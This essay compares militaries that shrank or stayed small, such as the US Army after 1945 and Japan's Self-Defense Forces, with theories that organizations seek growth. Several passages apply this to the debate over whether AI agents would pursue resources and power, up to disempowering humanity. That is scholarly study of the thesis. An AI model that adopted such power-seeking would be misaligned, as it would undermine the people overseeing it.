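# Militaries that did not expand as evidence against convergent organizational drives

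## Why militaries are expected to expand, and what would count against it

Economists and political scientists who study public organizations have long predicted that armed forces will seek more money, more people and more freedom from government orders, whatever their task. On this view, the chiefs of a coastal patrol fleet and a nuclear missile command should make much the same requests in yearly budget talks, even though their work is very different. Some researchers who study advanced AI similarly predict that artificial agents will tend to seek resources and power, because these help with whatever goal an agent has.

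At first glance, history fits the prediction poorly. The United States Army discharged most of its soldiers after 1945. Japan's postwar forces stayed small for decades. China's army has cut its own ranks several times and given up its extensive business holdings. Sweden could have built an atomic bomb but did not. None of these forces revolted. Each is a case of non-expansion, meaning that a force shrinks, stays small, declines a mission or stays within a limit that others set, for whatever reason.

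Whether a military that did not expand counts as evidence against a convergent drive depends on why it did not expand. Two explanations look the same from a distance. The officers may have had no great wish to grow, which would make the wish contingent, meaning that it depends on a particular culture, set of incentives or set of institutions and is absent without them. Or they may have wished to grow but met restraint, meaning anything outside a force's own wishes that stops it from growing, such as a law, a budget, a rival service, a lack of recruits or the fear of punishment.

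Saying that an army "wants" something is shorthand, since an army consists of people. The evidence for what it wants is what its senior officers request, lobby for, resist and trade away. An organizational drive is a tendency of an organization to seek something for its own benefit and beyond what its task requires, so not every request is evidence of one. For example, air force chiefs who ask for more fighters because a neighbour has doubled its bombers may simply be doing their job.

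### The bureau that maximizes its budget

The best-known formal version of this prediction is in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968), written by an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. Niskanen assumed that officials maximize their bureau's total budget. He listed the things an official might care about, including salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the bureau is to run and to change, and argued that they all rise with the budget. On this account, even an official who cares much more about the public good than about money will want a bigger budget. This is a convergence argument, because people with quite different motives end up seeking the same means.

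Niskanen argued that a bureau can get the large budget it wants because it offers its whole output for a single budget, which buyers can only accept or refuse. The surplus value of the early units can then cover the losses on later ones. In his worked example, buyers value the first unit at about 200 and each further unit at 1 less, while the average cost of a unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with every unit added. A competitive industry stops at 100 units, where the average cost and the value of another unit are both 100. The bureau's budget can be as large as the total value of its output, 200Q − Q²/2, where Q is the number of units, and must cover its total cost, 75Q + Q²/4. The two are equal at Q = 166.7, so the bureau produces two-thirds more than the competitive industry, with a budget of 19,444. Its last unit adds 158 to total cost and is worth 33.

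A fall in demand for defence, as when a war ends, can be modelled by changing 200 to 150 and leaving everything else the same. The two formulas then meet at 100 units and a budget of 10,000. The bureau has lost two-fifths of its output and nearly half of its money, although its chiefs want a large budget as much as before. Niskanen's model therefore allows for deep cuts to an army, provided that the people who pay for it have come to value its product less. A bureau whose chiefs could have had more money and did not try for it would contradict the model. Niskanen expected chiefs to try hard, and to spend a good part of their time promoting demand, for instance by citing a military "requirement" to be met regardless of cost.

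The weak point is the assumption that everything an official values rises with the budget. In the rival bureau-shaping model, senior officials would rather work in a small, elite agency close to political power than run a large one with many staff and risks. Niskanen himself suggested paying the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff more when its budget is smaller for a given output. If that would work, officials want larger budgets because of how they are paid, and changing the pay scale would remove that desire.

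Niskanen acknowledged that the model is hard to test on armed forces. One can compare a public hospital with a private one, but the Department of Defense is the only producer of its service. He could suggest only comparing such a bureau with itself at different times or with similar bureaus in other countries. Armies that did not expand make these comparisons possible.

### Uncertainty, careers and the core mission

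Militaries would also be expected to expand in order to reduce uncertainty, regardless of any effect on pay. Large organizations work by routine, and routines break down when money, recruits or instructions arrive in unexpected amounts or change without notice. Armies are more exposed to uncertainty than most organizations because they spend years preparing for wars they cannot properly rehearse. A bigger force has slack to absorb shocks, a richer one can plan further ahead, and autonomy, the freedom to run its own affairs without outside direction, keeps politicians from disrupting its plans. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* gives the standard military version of this argument, which is that armed forces seek size, wealth and autonomy because these reduce uncertainty.

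Posen tested the theory against balance-of-power theory, on which states shape their forces in response to the strength of other states. His cases, all from between the world wars, were the German Blitzkrieg, the British air defence system and the defensive French doctrine associated with the Maginot Line. Balance-of-power theory proved the more useful of the two. But on Posen's evidence, each service in interwar Britain argued for the doctrine that would bring it the largest budget and the most autonomy, and civilians in Europe tightened their control over their armed forces as the danger from abroad grew in the 1930s. If so, the organizational drive was visible but something else decided the outcome, and the result may not count against the drive itself.

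In *Militarism*, the political scientist Van Evera (2001) gives the fullest account of why officers in particular should want growth. Unlike a government lawyer, who can move to a private firm, an infantry colonel can sell his skills only to the military or, at best, to the arms industry, which depends on the same budget. Military careers are also unusually competitive, and most officers face retirement in mid-life because there are few posts at the top. Growth creates more of these posts, so for many officers it can be what Van Evera calls "career salvation". Van Evera identifies two further pressures, which push militaries towards autonomy and political activity. Changes in technology and adversaries constantly require militaries to innovate, which threatens people whose expertise is in the old methods. Armies also have natural enemies at home, including taxpayers, pacifists and potential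 conscripts.

His best number comes from a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, which reported that in every year since the Second World War, the American armed forces had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the President and Congress judged adequate. One senior officer told them, "I'll ask for all I think I can get." The figure is less decisive than it looks, because it is measured against the civilians' judgement of what was enough, and officers who would have to fight the war may honestly set the level higher. Anyone who expects a cut will also pad the request. Still, caution alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large gap in the same direction every year, under presidents of both parties. The officer also tied the size of his request to what he thought he could get, so a modest request from a less hopeful officer need not mean that he wants little.

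Alexis de Tocqueville had gone further in 1835. He reasoned that officers seek promotion, that promotions come when an army grows, and that armies grow in war, so officers favour war. Van Evera rejects this conclusion because he finds no evidence that armed forces benefit from war as organizations, or believe that they do. He cites a Tsarist Russian officer who complained that war "spoils the armies". Nor does he find officers consistently more warlike than civilians. Israeli commanders pressed reluctant ministers before the wars of 1956 and 1967, but German generals in the 1930s were more cautious than Hitler's government, and Marshal Mannerheim tried to pull Finnish politicians back from war in 1939. Van Evera admits that this tally is rough, since nobody had done a worldwide survey. He still accepts Tocqueville's link between promotion and growth, which is central to his own theory, and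 rejects only the step from growth to war.

Van Evera expects officers to seek growth, but not as their main goal. He argues that organizations also protect their "essence", the missions and methods that give their present members jobs and standing, and that they choose essence over size when they can't have both. The Royal Air Force of the 1930s saw itself as a bomber force and resisted civilian demands to put money into fighters. As late as May 1940, weeks before the Battle of Britain, the Air Staff tried to shut down the production lines for the Spitfire and the Hurricane. A service can thus try to stop the supply of its own aircraft without being indifferent to its own interests.

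This ranking complicates the search for counterexamples. A force that turns down a mission may be protecting the missions it prefers. Support for disarmament can be self-serving too. In the 1950s the American army leaned towards nuclear disarmament, which would have raised its importance relative to the air force. During the Cold War it was also more open than the other services to limits on long-range nuclear weapons, which it did not own, but less open to limits on its own missile defences. Even the absence of coups is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to Van Evera, professional officers would mostly rather not govern, because running a country would damage the fighting organization they belong to.

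### How much the theory concedes

Van Evera does not think these impulses usually prevail. He defines militarism as a condition in which the armed forces do much to shape what civilians believe about security, and use that influence to persuade society that force is necessary and useful. He counts only two full-blown cases, Wilhelmine Germany and Imperial Japan. He calls his account a hothouse theory because militarism appears only under special conditions. Officers must live apart from civilian society, the public must be unaware of the danger, the national ideology must tolerate soldiers in politics, and the country must be either a great power or isolated. Modest measures are enough to control militarism: educating officers alongside civilians, teaching the history, keeping high legal barriers against military activity in politics, and making sure that some civilians know the subject.

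On its own, this is a fairly optimistic theory about restraint. But he adds that the root cause is permanent. Industrial societies divide labour, which produces specialized armies, and these will always have what he calls a "buried impulse" to protect their interests at the public's expense. If an army that pushes for its interests confirms the theory, and one that doesn't is assumed to have buried the impulse, then no army's behaviour could count against the theory.

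The same chapter suggests a better approach, because Van Evera separates a military's will to influence society from its ability to do so. The Soviet armed forces had the will. They resented their confinement and argued a highly militaristic view of the world to anyone who would listen, but the Communist Party forbade them to broadcast it to the public. The Israeli armed forces, he thinks, have had the ability but little of the will. They have great influence over public opinion and have not used it to militarize society, because their officers live in close contact with civilians. If he is right about Israel, a military's will to seek political influence depends on its circumstances. The Israeli example does not settle whether the same is true of the wish for size and money, because a large army in a country under threat has little need to campaign for its budget.

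### The same argument about artificial agents

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, survival and power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in 2012. He wrote that certain instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

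In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the inference by separating three claims that readers tend to treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help an agent achieve its goals across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Neither of the later claims follows from the one before it. Thorstad remarks that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents have several goals at once, and something can be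 useful for one of them without being worth the harm to the others.

Thorstad's target is an argument about human extinction and disempowerment, but the distinctions apply fairly well to armies. Whether growth is useful to a force, whether its officers seek it, and whether the force obtains it are separate questions. Hardly anyone doubts that growth is usually useful, and Niskanen, Posen and Van Evera all argue from its usefulness to the conclusion that officers seek it. The record of army sizes, on which the puzzle about non-expansion rests, shows only what forces obtained. The dispute is over whether officers seek growth, and the fact that an army shrank does not show that it had no drive to grow, because its officers may have sought growth without obtaining it.

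The strength of the drive also matters. An army that asks a parliamentary committee for 10 percent more is like a person who wants a pay rise, while an army that overthrows the government to get the 10 percent is like a person who robs a bank. The fact that shrinking armies did not revolt is decent evidence against an unlimited appetite, but almost no evidence against a moderate one. It may also be weak evidence about agents in a stronger position. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that instrumental convergence predicts most for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and few armies have ever had that chance.

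A convergent drive is one that organizations or agents with very different goals would share, because the thing they seek helps with almost any goal. Not every common drive is of this type. In Van Evera's account of careers, officers want growth because it is good for officers, and they would want it even if it did nothing for the country's defence. An army with guaranteed promotions and easy routes into civilian work would have a weaker drive to grow, and an organization without careers would lack this source of the drive. The argument from uncertainty is closer to Bostrom's, since predictable money and autonomy help with nearly any task. It therefore matters which mechanism leads armies to seek growth, and a long list of armies that sought it would not by itself identify the mechanism.

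The two literatures unexpectedly agree on some of the drives they predict. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) reports a result by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow: if one assumes little about the people who design artificial agents, only a few pursuits are convergent. These are preserving one's options and present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Size and wealth are not on the list. Two of the items look much like what Van Evera expects armies to prize, which is conserving their essence and reducing uncertainty. The likeness is only suggestive, because Gallow's agents are idealized reasoners and armies are not. But it is a reason not to treat growth as the best test of a common drive, since stubbornly defending existing missions may be the more general tendency.

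### Why a small army proves little

Suppose that the chiefs of a force are deciding whether to ask for growth. Let q be the chance that the request succeeds, G the gain to the force if it does, and C the penalty if the government refuses, which might be a hostile hearing, lost goodwill or a general's dismissal. The chiefs ask when

q × G > (1 − q) × C.

In a hypothetical example, a force's chiefs stand to gain G = 10 if their request to expand succeeds and face a penalty of C = 2 if it fails. When the chance of success, q, is 0.1, the expected gain is 1.0 and the expected penalty is 1.8, so they stay silent. When q is 0.5, the expected gain is 5 and the expected penalty is 1, so they ask. The switch comes at q = C/(G + C), which here is one in six. Chiefs who see nothing to gain from growth (G = 0) never ask, whatever the value of q.

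When the chance of success, q, is 0.1, neither a military that wants to expand nor one that is content asks for more, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the chiefs do not ask, we can infer only that G, the value they place on expansion, is at most C × (1 − q)/q, where C is the penalty for a failed request. With C = 2 and q = 0.1, that limit is 18, which excludes very little. The limit falls to 2 at q = 0.5 and to about 0.2 at q = 0.9. Not asking is therefore more informative when success is likelier or the penalty is smaller, and an observer can distinguish the two militaries by seeing whether they ask once restraints loosen.

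Van Evera observes that the government of a lesser power usually meets a threat by looking for allies, because a country like Belgium could never build a military strong enough to stop one like Germany. Its officers have little to gain by describing the world as dangerous, since they would not get the money anyway. In the model, their q is low, and the modest size of such armies is almost no evidence of what their officers would like.

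The model omits some things that matter for reading real cases. Restraint seldom changes alone. A war scare makes parliaments more willing to spend, but it also makes a larger army more necessary, so a jump in requests during a scare does not show whether officers wanted growth for its own sake or were responding to the danger. A better test is a period in which money or permission became easier to get while the danger stayed about the same. G can also be negative, when growth comes with a mission that the officers despise. The model also treats officers' wishes as fixed, but long restraint may change them. Under civilian control, elected or party leaders, not officers, decide the size, budget and use of the armed forces. A young officer in such a system may learn that asking for too much is improper and come to believe it. Van Evera notes that German officers now study what their predecessors'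 political activism led to. After a generation or two, such restraint has become organizational culture, the shared beliefs in an organization about what it is for and how its work should be done. Some scholars, notably Elizabeth Kier, hold that culture shapes what officers want from the start.

Whether an armed force that did not expand counts against a drive to expand depends first on what its officers asked for, and then on who decided its size. Budget requests, memoranda and testimony are better evidence of what the officers wanted than troop numbers are, and a force that shrank by half while its chiefs fought every cut is evidence for a drive. If a president, a party leader or a finance ministry set the figure, it reflects their preferences. If the officers chose it themselves, it may reflect their own, unless they were making a pre-emptive cut, a reduction that an organization proposes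 to avoid a deeper one from outside.

What the officers got in return also matters. A force that gives up soldiers for better weapons, higher pay or more autonomy may have gained something it values more, on Van Evera's ranking. If an army's requests rose as soon as the money or permission was there, it had wanted more all along. The hard case for the theory would be a force whose chiefs went years without asking for more, even though they could probably have had it at little risk to themselves and with no threat to the missions they valued.

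## The United States Army after 1945

The United States Army had about 8 million members when Japan surrendered in August 1945, and 684,000 on 1 July 1947. Epley (1999), in *America's First Cold War Army 1945–1950*, counts 89 divisions in 1945, 16 in June 1946 and 12 a year later. The usual comparison of membership slightly exaggerates the fall, because the 1945 figure includes the Army's airmen and the 1947 figure does not. The Army's official history, the Office of the Chief of Military History's *Peace Becomes Cold War, 1945-1950*, gives 306,000 airmen for the summer of 1947, which brings the total to 990,000. Even with airmen included, the Army lost nearly nine-tenths of its members in under two years. Generals who tried to stop the reduction did no more than argue and delay.

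The United States Army's internal planning papers make its lack of expansion after 1945 a considerably weaker counterexample to the idea that armies seek size than it first appears.

### Discharge by points

General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, set up a small office in July 1943 to plan both the discharge of the wartime army and the shape of the peacetime one. After the First World War the Army had sent whole units home together. That would have been unfair in 1945, because even the oldest divisions contained many men who had arrived as replacements in the last months of the fighting. *A Kernel of Air Force Strategy* (Neitzke, 2014), a thesis by an American air force officer, reports that the planners polled soldiers overseas, who wanted men with long service abroad and men with children to leave first.

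The Army turned these preferences into a point system. *The Points Were All That Mattered*, from the National WWII Museum, gives the formula. A soldier earned one point for each month in the Army, another for each month overseas, five for each campaign, five for a medal or a wound, and twelve for each child up to three. He needed 85 points to go home in May 1945 and 50 by the end of the year. A man with 30 months' service, 18 of them overseas, two campaigns and one child had 70 points, too few in May but enough by December. Childless men complained that they might have become fathers too if the Army had left them in America.

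Thousands of families wrote to Congress. *Bring the Boys Home* (Sharp, 1976) lists delegations from the Wives in Waiting Club, the Bring Home Daddy Clubs and the Servicemen's Fathers Release Association. The miners' union wanted miners back, the mayor of New York wanted policemen, and college coaches wanted football stars. In Sharp's view, little of this pressure was organized, and congressmen knew it was genuine. Many people also accused the armed forces of empire-building, a suspicion that Niskanen turned into a formal model two decades later.

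From September to December 1945 the Army discharged an average of 1.2 million soldiers a month. Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Marshall in November, saw that at this rate he would soon have too few soldiers to occupy Germany and Japan. On 4 January 1946 the War Department announced that it would slow discharges. Between 10,000 and 20,000 soldiers demonstrated in Manila, and others protested in China, England, France, Germany, Hawaii and California. Eisenhower went ahead with a six-month transition to a simpler rule, which discharged drafted men after two years' service. Even so, the Army shed more than half of its remaining strength in the first six months of 1946, and the official history reports that the outcry faded only after that.

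Eisenhower wanted more soldiers than he was going to get. That alone is poor evidence of an organizational drive, since the government had given him two defeated countries to occupy. The Army's planners had made proposals before anyone knew how large the occupations would be, and those proposals are better evidence.

### The figures Marshall sent back

Those planners had the experience of 1919 and the years that followed in mind. After the First World War, the War Department had proposed universal military training, under which all eligible young men would train for a period and then form a reserve, but Congress never seriously considered it. The National Defense Act of 1920 authorized a Regular Army of 280,000, but Congress and the administration would not pay for it, and the Army shrank to half that size by 1921 and to 113,000 by 1927. Marshall had lived through this, and he brought Brigadier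 General John McAuley Palmer, the architect of the 1920 act, out of retirement to advise on plans for the Army after the Second World War.

Epley reports that the planners' figure for the postwar active force, ground and air together, usually ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 million, and that Marshall repeatedly rejected their submissions because he thought Congress would not fund them. Neitzke describes one of these rejections in detail. In August 1944 the planners finished a scheme for 1.1 million regular troops, 630,000 trainees and a reserve of 3 million. On 12 November Major General Ray Porter, of Marshall's staff, warned that if the cost estimates leaked, the public would turn against all the War Department's proposals for the postwar forces. The next day Marshall sent the scheme back as "improbable of accomplishment, however desirable". By February 1945 the planners had cut the number of regular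 troops from 1.1 million to 330,000.

In May 1945 the Navy announced that it would need at least 660,000 sailors in peacetime. Fearing that funding would depend on size, Marshall's staff proposed internally a regular army of more than 770,000 soldiers, over twice the figure in the February plan. Neitzke describes Marshall as appalled. No new enemy had appeared since February. The staff were responding to a rival's bid for the budget, which makes their proposal one of the clearer signs of an organizational drive in this episode.

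It is harder to judge whether the larger wartime figures, such as 1.5 million soldiers, were too high, because nobody had told the planners what the postwar Army would be for. They received no guidance on foreign policy from the President or the State Department. In November 1945, two months after the war, the Secretary of War asked the Secretary of State for the country's ultimate objectives so that he could work out the size of the Army. The Secretary of State replied that he could not yet answer some of the questions definitely.

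Some of the planners left a record of their motives. Edward Rowny, later a lieutenant general, joined the Strategic Plans Section of the War Department's Operations Division in May 1945. In *Engineer Memoirs* (Rowny 1995), an interview published by the Army's engineers, he recalled that he and his colleagues did not want the Army to "dwindle in size to a point where it would have little influence". Influence is close to what Niskanen and Van Evera would expect officers to care about, but Rowny gave other reasons too. The group did not want the country to be caught by surprise again and forced to mobilize in a hurry, and it thought that troops stationed in the right places could prevent a war. Rowny was recalling a job he had held decades earlier, and his account does not show which reason mattered most.

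The War Department finally approved a plan in November 1945, just before Marshall retired. It called for 4.5 million active and reserve troops, and the Operations Division put the smallest acceptable active force at 1.55 million. The plan assumed that Congress would enact universal military training, and it became irrelevant when Congress did not. Epley found few later documents that mention it.

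### Universal military training

Marshall wanted a small standing army but a very large trained reserve, with universal training linking the two. Under the 1944 scheme, the Army would have had 630,000 trainees in its camps, nearly twice the 330,000 regulars that Marshall was prepared to defend in public. The trainees would have remained civilians, however, and gone home within a year. A reserve of civilians is an indirect way to create the senior posts that Van Evera expects officers to want. Marshall's preference fits better with his stated reason, which was that Americans disliked large standing armies and would not pay for one.

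The War Department lobbied in earnest for this programme. Two days after Marshall rejected the larger plan, the department's chief of legislative liaison, Persons (1944), set out in *Memorandum for the Assistant Secretary of War* the organized effort needed to get universal training through Congress, and the Assistant Secretary approved it. The department was thus holding back one request while preparing a campaign for another, as the asking model in the previous section predicts when chiefs want a lot and think one request is more likely to succeed than the other.

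Even the favoured request, universal training, made Marshall's staff nervous. A pamphlet by Kirk (1944) laid out the arguments for and against it. The War Department had printed 200,000 copies by October 1944, when members of Marshall's staff decided that the pamphlet was too political and might anger Republicans in Congress. The department destroyed every bound copy.

The campaign failed anyway. The National WWII Museum's *Military Service and the Draft Post-World War II* reports that public support in Gallup polls stayed above 65 percent from 1945 to 1956, but that most of these supporters were not prepared to fight for the idea. Pacifists, churches and educators did fight against it, as did civil rights advocates, who opposed extending a segregated institution, and segregationists, who feared an integrated one. Senator Robert Taft called it government overreach. It would have cost about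 $2 billion, and many in Congress thought that the air force and the atomic bomb had made mass armies obsolete.

### The airmen's seventy groups

The officers of the Army Air Forces, which were still part of the Army, behaved much more as the theory of bureaucracy predicts. They wanted an independent service and believed that only a large force could justify one. Their first postwar plan, finished in February 1944, called for 105 air groups and a million airmen. Neitzke judges that the plan was not based on any detailed study of possible wars, and that 105 was a large number that enough senior officials supported. When the War Department's planners offered them 16 groups under Marshall's budget, the officers refused, and only then, in January 1945, began to name foreign powers whose air forces might be a danger.

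The Army Air Forces eventually settled on a goal of 70 groups. Neitzke explains that its leaders counted in groups because Congress could easily trim a figure like 400,000 men, whereas losing one or two groups out of 70 would look serious. General Henry Arnold, their commander, wrote after the war that the number might have been based more on costs than on the state of the world. Neitzke reads this as an admission that the 70-group goal was a tool for defeating universal training, which competed for the same money. Neitzke admires these men and presents them as models for today's air force, so he had no motive to make their arithmetic look worse than it was.

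The rest of the Army then supported the airmen's independence, although the airmen made up nearly a third of its strength in 1947. A simple theory of size cannot explain this. Eisenhower agreed with Arnold that the Army would back a separate air force if the airmen kept supporting troops on the ground. He and his staff also calculated that separate plans for ground and air forces would strengthen both against the Navy. Van Evera's ranking of essence above size can account for the Army's decision, because bombing distant cities had never been the essence of an army. Still, the Army's leaders helped to give away some 300,000 people in return for a promise of close air support and a better position in the budget contest. They had second thoughts. Rowny remembered that the Army had no idea how large an air force its airmen were planning, and that it later joined the Navy to keep the new service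 from growing too big.

### Did the Army return to its old size?

Some scholars of war and the state argue that armed forces shrink after each war but never quite return to their prewar size. If this were generally true, even the demobilization of 1945–47 would count as expansion when the postwar army is compared with the prewar one.

In 1939 the Army had 187,893 members, including its Air Corps. In the summer of 1947, still including its air forces, it had 990,000, more than five times as many. After the Air Force became a separate service later that year, the Army's figures covered only ground troops. They fell to a low of 538,000 in June 1948 and stood at 591,000 when the Korean War began in June 1950. Even the ground army of 1948 was nearly three times the size of the 1939 ground and air forces combined. The War Department's budget also rose, from just over $1 billion in 1939 to $7.3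 billion in the first peacetime year after the war, although inflation accounts for part of the increase.

This supports the ratchet, but the aftermath of the First World War does not. The Army had 291,800 soldiers in mid-1917, just after the United States entered the war, and 113,000 in 1927. A count from the first months of a war is an imperfect baseline, but nothing in these numbers suggests that the Army kept its wartime gains. A general drive to grow should have operated after both world wars, yet the Army kept almost none of its growth after the first and a great deal after the second, with many of the same officers.

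The biggest difference was in the Army's work. About half of the Army was overseas throughout the demobilization, mostly occupying Germany and Japan. In June 1948 it had four divisions in Japan, two in Korea, one and a third in Germany, and only three at home. Eisenhower complained that the Army's money and numbers went largely to "the consequences of victory" and did little for its fighting power. The occupations were his best argument for a large army, and a chief of staff who valued size for its own sake might have welcomed them more.

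In the best-known statistical work on the question, *War Making and State Making*, Rasler and Thompson (1985) examined government spending and taxation over a much longer period in several great powers, including Britain and the United States. They found that the largest wars, which they call global wars, tended to raise spending permanently, while the effects of most smaller wars faded. Spending unrelated to war also rose permanently. That makes it hard to attribute the lasting increases to soldiers' ambitions alone, because generals had no reason to lobby for civilian programmes. New taxes, war debts and a public used to bigger government would produce the same pattern whatever the generals wanted.

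### Who held the Army down

Civilians, not officers, determined the Army's final size. President Truman calculated military budgets by subtracting all other spending from revenue and offering the services what was left. For the year to June 1947, he limited the Army, including its airmen, to just over a million. Congress refused to enact universal military training. After the draft lapsed in March 1947, too few young men enlisted. The Army needed 30,000 recruits a month that spring and was getting 20,000. By the end of demobilization it was about 100,000 below the strength Congress had authorized, and it did not reach its authorized strength in any year before the Korean War.

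The Army was partly responsible for this. The War Department did not ask Congress to renew the draft, because more than a million men had volunteered in the thirteen months after Japan's surrender and it expected universal training to pass. The department had misjudged the supply of recruits rather than chosen to forgo growth. It had pleaded for an extension of the draft only a year before, and it launched a national advertising campaign as soon as enlistments fell.

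In return for shrinking, the Army gained little beyond the bargain over air support, but it did protect its schools. Students in Army schools made up 15 percent of all soldiers in fiscal year 1948 and 19 percent in 1949, while the divisions were badly short of men. The Army's leaders believed that the schools had saved it between the wars by preserving the skills needed to build a larger army. Protecting them makes sense for an organization that expects to expand again, but one that simply wants competent officers would do the same.

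In 1947, before the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia alarmed Congress, the Army's staff drew up a programme for 25 divisions, 12 of them active and 13 in the National Guard. Congress raised the Army's budget by almost a third for the year beginning in July 1948 and brought back the draft, and the staff began carrying out the programme. Truman cut the budget again a year later. The expansion is not a clean test of what the Army wanted, because the money came as the Cold War was worsening, and the Berlin blockade began in the summer of 1948. The programme's early date is better evidence, since the staff wrote it while budgets were still falling.

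Epley finds that the Army never made the case for a mass army to fight the Soviets in Europe, though it had strong grounds for one. This counts against a strong drive for size. The Army's ground commanders named the Soviet Union as the most likely enemy as early as 1947, and Marshall later recalled that, as Secretary of State, he had faced more than 260 Soviet divisions with one and a third in the whole United States. But the Army's planners expected the next war to open with a sudden attack from the air, which strengthened the air force's claim on the budget and weakened their own. Habits of thought from the last war seem to have limited what they asked for at least as much as tact did.

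Marshall himself may be an exception. Rowny concluded from talks with people close to Marshall that rapid demobilization was his personal philosophy, because he saw little use for military force in peacetime. Time's *End of an Army*, written while the discharges were under way, instead describes him as "worriedly and unwillingly presiding" over the dissolution of American military power. In November 1944 Marshall had called the larger army desirable but objected that it could not be had, which at least partly supports the magazine's account. But even if Rowny was right, the officers who worked for Marshall strongly wanted the army to grow, and he overruled them.

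Very little of the army's desire for a larger force reached the public record. In 1946 the Secretary of War asked Congress for 1.07 million soldiers and airmen by July 1947 and a budget of $7.1 billion. Congress approved exactly those numbers and slightly more money. But the request already matched Truman's ceiling, and over three years Marshall had turned down larger figures before any congressman could see them. A historian who had only the hearings would therefore wrongly conclude that the army got everything it wanted. For most armies nobody has published the rejected drafts, so their chiefs' small requests are weaker evidence that they wanted little.

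## Japan's Self-Defense Forces

Japan's Self-Defense Forces, founded in 1954, consist of a ground, a maritime and an air service. Their officers have worked under tight limits for most of the past seventy years, while American officers after 1945 did so for about five, until the Korean War. For decades Japan spent around 1 percent of its national product on the forces, one of the smallest shares among rich countries. In 2022 the government began a large build-up, so researchers can compare what the forces asked for before and after the limits loosened.

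### How the limits worked

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and bars the country from ever maintaining land, sea or air forces. The government nevertheless set up a police reserve in 1950, after North Korea invaded the South, and turned it into the National Safety Force in 1952 and the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Government lawyers argued that Article 9 leaves Japan the right to defend itself and therefore allows the minimum force needed for that. This standard doesn't set a number of soldiers, but it gave opponents a constitutional objection to every increase and required officials to show that each new weapon was for defence.

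Japan's exclusively defensive posture came from this reading. Japan would use force only after an attack and only as much as it needed, and it would not buy weapons suited mainly to attacking others, such as long-range bombers. Berger, writing in the 1990s, adds in *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan* that Japan avoided helicopter carriers and aerial refueling aircraft, and that parliament barred the forces from serving abroad. These rules restricted the forces' missions and equipment more than their budget.

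In November 1976, the cabinet decided to keep yearly defence spending within 1 percent of gross national product. This still allowed spending to rise with the economy. If national product grows by 4 percent a year, a budget fixed at 1 percent of it grows by 48 percent in ten years. The government dropped the ceiling in 1986 and replaced it, Berger reports, with a five-year budget meant to control the pace of growth. Spending reached only 1.004 percent of national product in 1987 and was below 1 percent again by 1990, which suggests that the ceiling was not the main thing holding the forces back.

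Restraints inside the bureaucracy probably did more to limit the forces' growth. Civilian officials ran the Defense Agency, which oversaw the forces, and kept a close watch on the uniformed staffs. The agency ranked low in the government and became a ministry only in 2007. Other ministries effectively controlled several of its key departments, including finance and procurement. A general who wanted more tanks first had to persuade the agency's civilians, including finance officials whose careers were in other ministries, and then the Finance Ministry and the cabinet.

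Japan's Finance Ministry had its own people inside the Defense Agency, knew what things cost and could strike out single items, so it did not face the take-it-or-leave-it offer of Niskanen's model. The cabinet also set a ceiling each summer on what ministries could request. The published requests of the Self-Defense Forces are therefore even more heavily filtered than those Marshall's War Department sent to Congress.

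### What officers risked and what they asked for

The best-known clash between an officer and the government came in July 1978, when General Hiroomi Kurisu, the country's most senior officer, told a weekly magazine that his forces might have to act outside the law if Japan were attacked by surprise. The law required an order from the prime minister before they could go into battle, and nobody had worked out what a unit under fire should do in the meantime. Shin Kanemaru, the politician who headed the Defense Agency, dismissed him. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda then tried to pass emergency legislation, but political resistance forced the government to weaken or drop its proposals. Parliament did not pass such laws until 2003.

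Kurisu wanted more autonomy, which Posen and Van Evera expect officers to prize. But he had also found a real gap in the law, as Fukuda's attempt to fill it confirms, so his remark is only weak evidence of an organizational drive. His dismissal showed other officers that they could lose their posts for making similar requests, so it is hard to tell whether their later silence reflected caution or a lack of interest in more autonomy.

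There are a few signs of what officers wanted. According to Berger, some military men favoured conscription, which would have produced a much larger army, but the idea never reached the political agenda. During the Gulf War of 1991, pragmatists in the defence and foreign affairs bureaucracies, who may or may not have included officers, urged the government to send a small symbolic force, as Italy and Belgium did, but public opposition ruled it out.

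Japan had no conscription, and the forces never found enough volunteers. During the Cold War the ground force had an authorized strength of 180,000 and an actual strength of about 155,000. In fiscal 2023 the three services together recruited about 10,000 people, roughly half their target. The small number of soldiers is therefore poor evidence that the chiefs didn't want more. The shortage was worst among the junior enlisted ranks, while officer posts were nearly full. Van Evera argues that officers want growth for the sake of their careers. If so, they have reason to defend a high authorized strength even when they cannot fill it, because the number of senior posts depends on how many units exist.

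### The dispute of 2004

In the autumn of 2004, Japan's government was revising its long-term defence plan. The Cold War was over, public debt was rising and the number of young people was falling. The Finance Ministry informally proposed to cut the ground force from 160,000 to 120,000 and to remove 50 to 60 percent of its tanks and artillery. The Japan Times learned from sources in the Defense Agency that officers of all three services had drafted an internal reply, arguing that the cuts could leave nuclear reactors open to attack and hamper disaster relief.

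The reply is the clearest evidence from these years of what Japanese officers wanted, because they wrote it themselves and not for the public. They wanted to keep what they had. Sailors and airmen helped to defend the ground force against cuts, whereas the American services after 1945 had each tried to grow at the others' expense. The Japanese sailors and airmen may have reasoned that any savings would go to the Finance Ministry and that their own ships and aircraft would be cut next.

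The classic purpose of a large ground force is to repel an invasion, but hardly anyone in Tokyo still expected one, so the officers cited terrorism and earthquakes instead. Niskanen would call this promoting demand, since an organization whose old task is fading has good reason to find new ones. But the officers did not invent the fear of raids. The government's review of the same year noted that North Korea maintained a large number of special operations troops.

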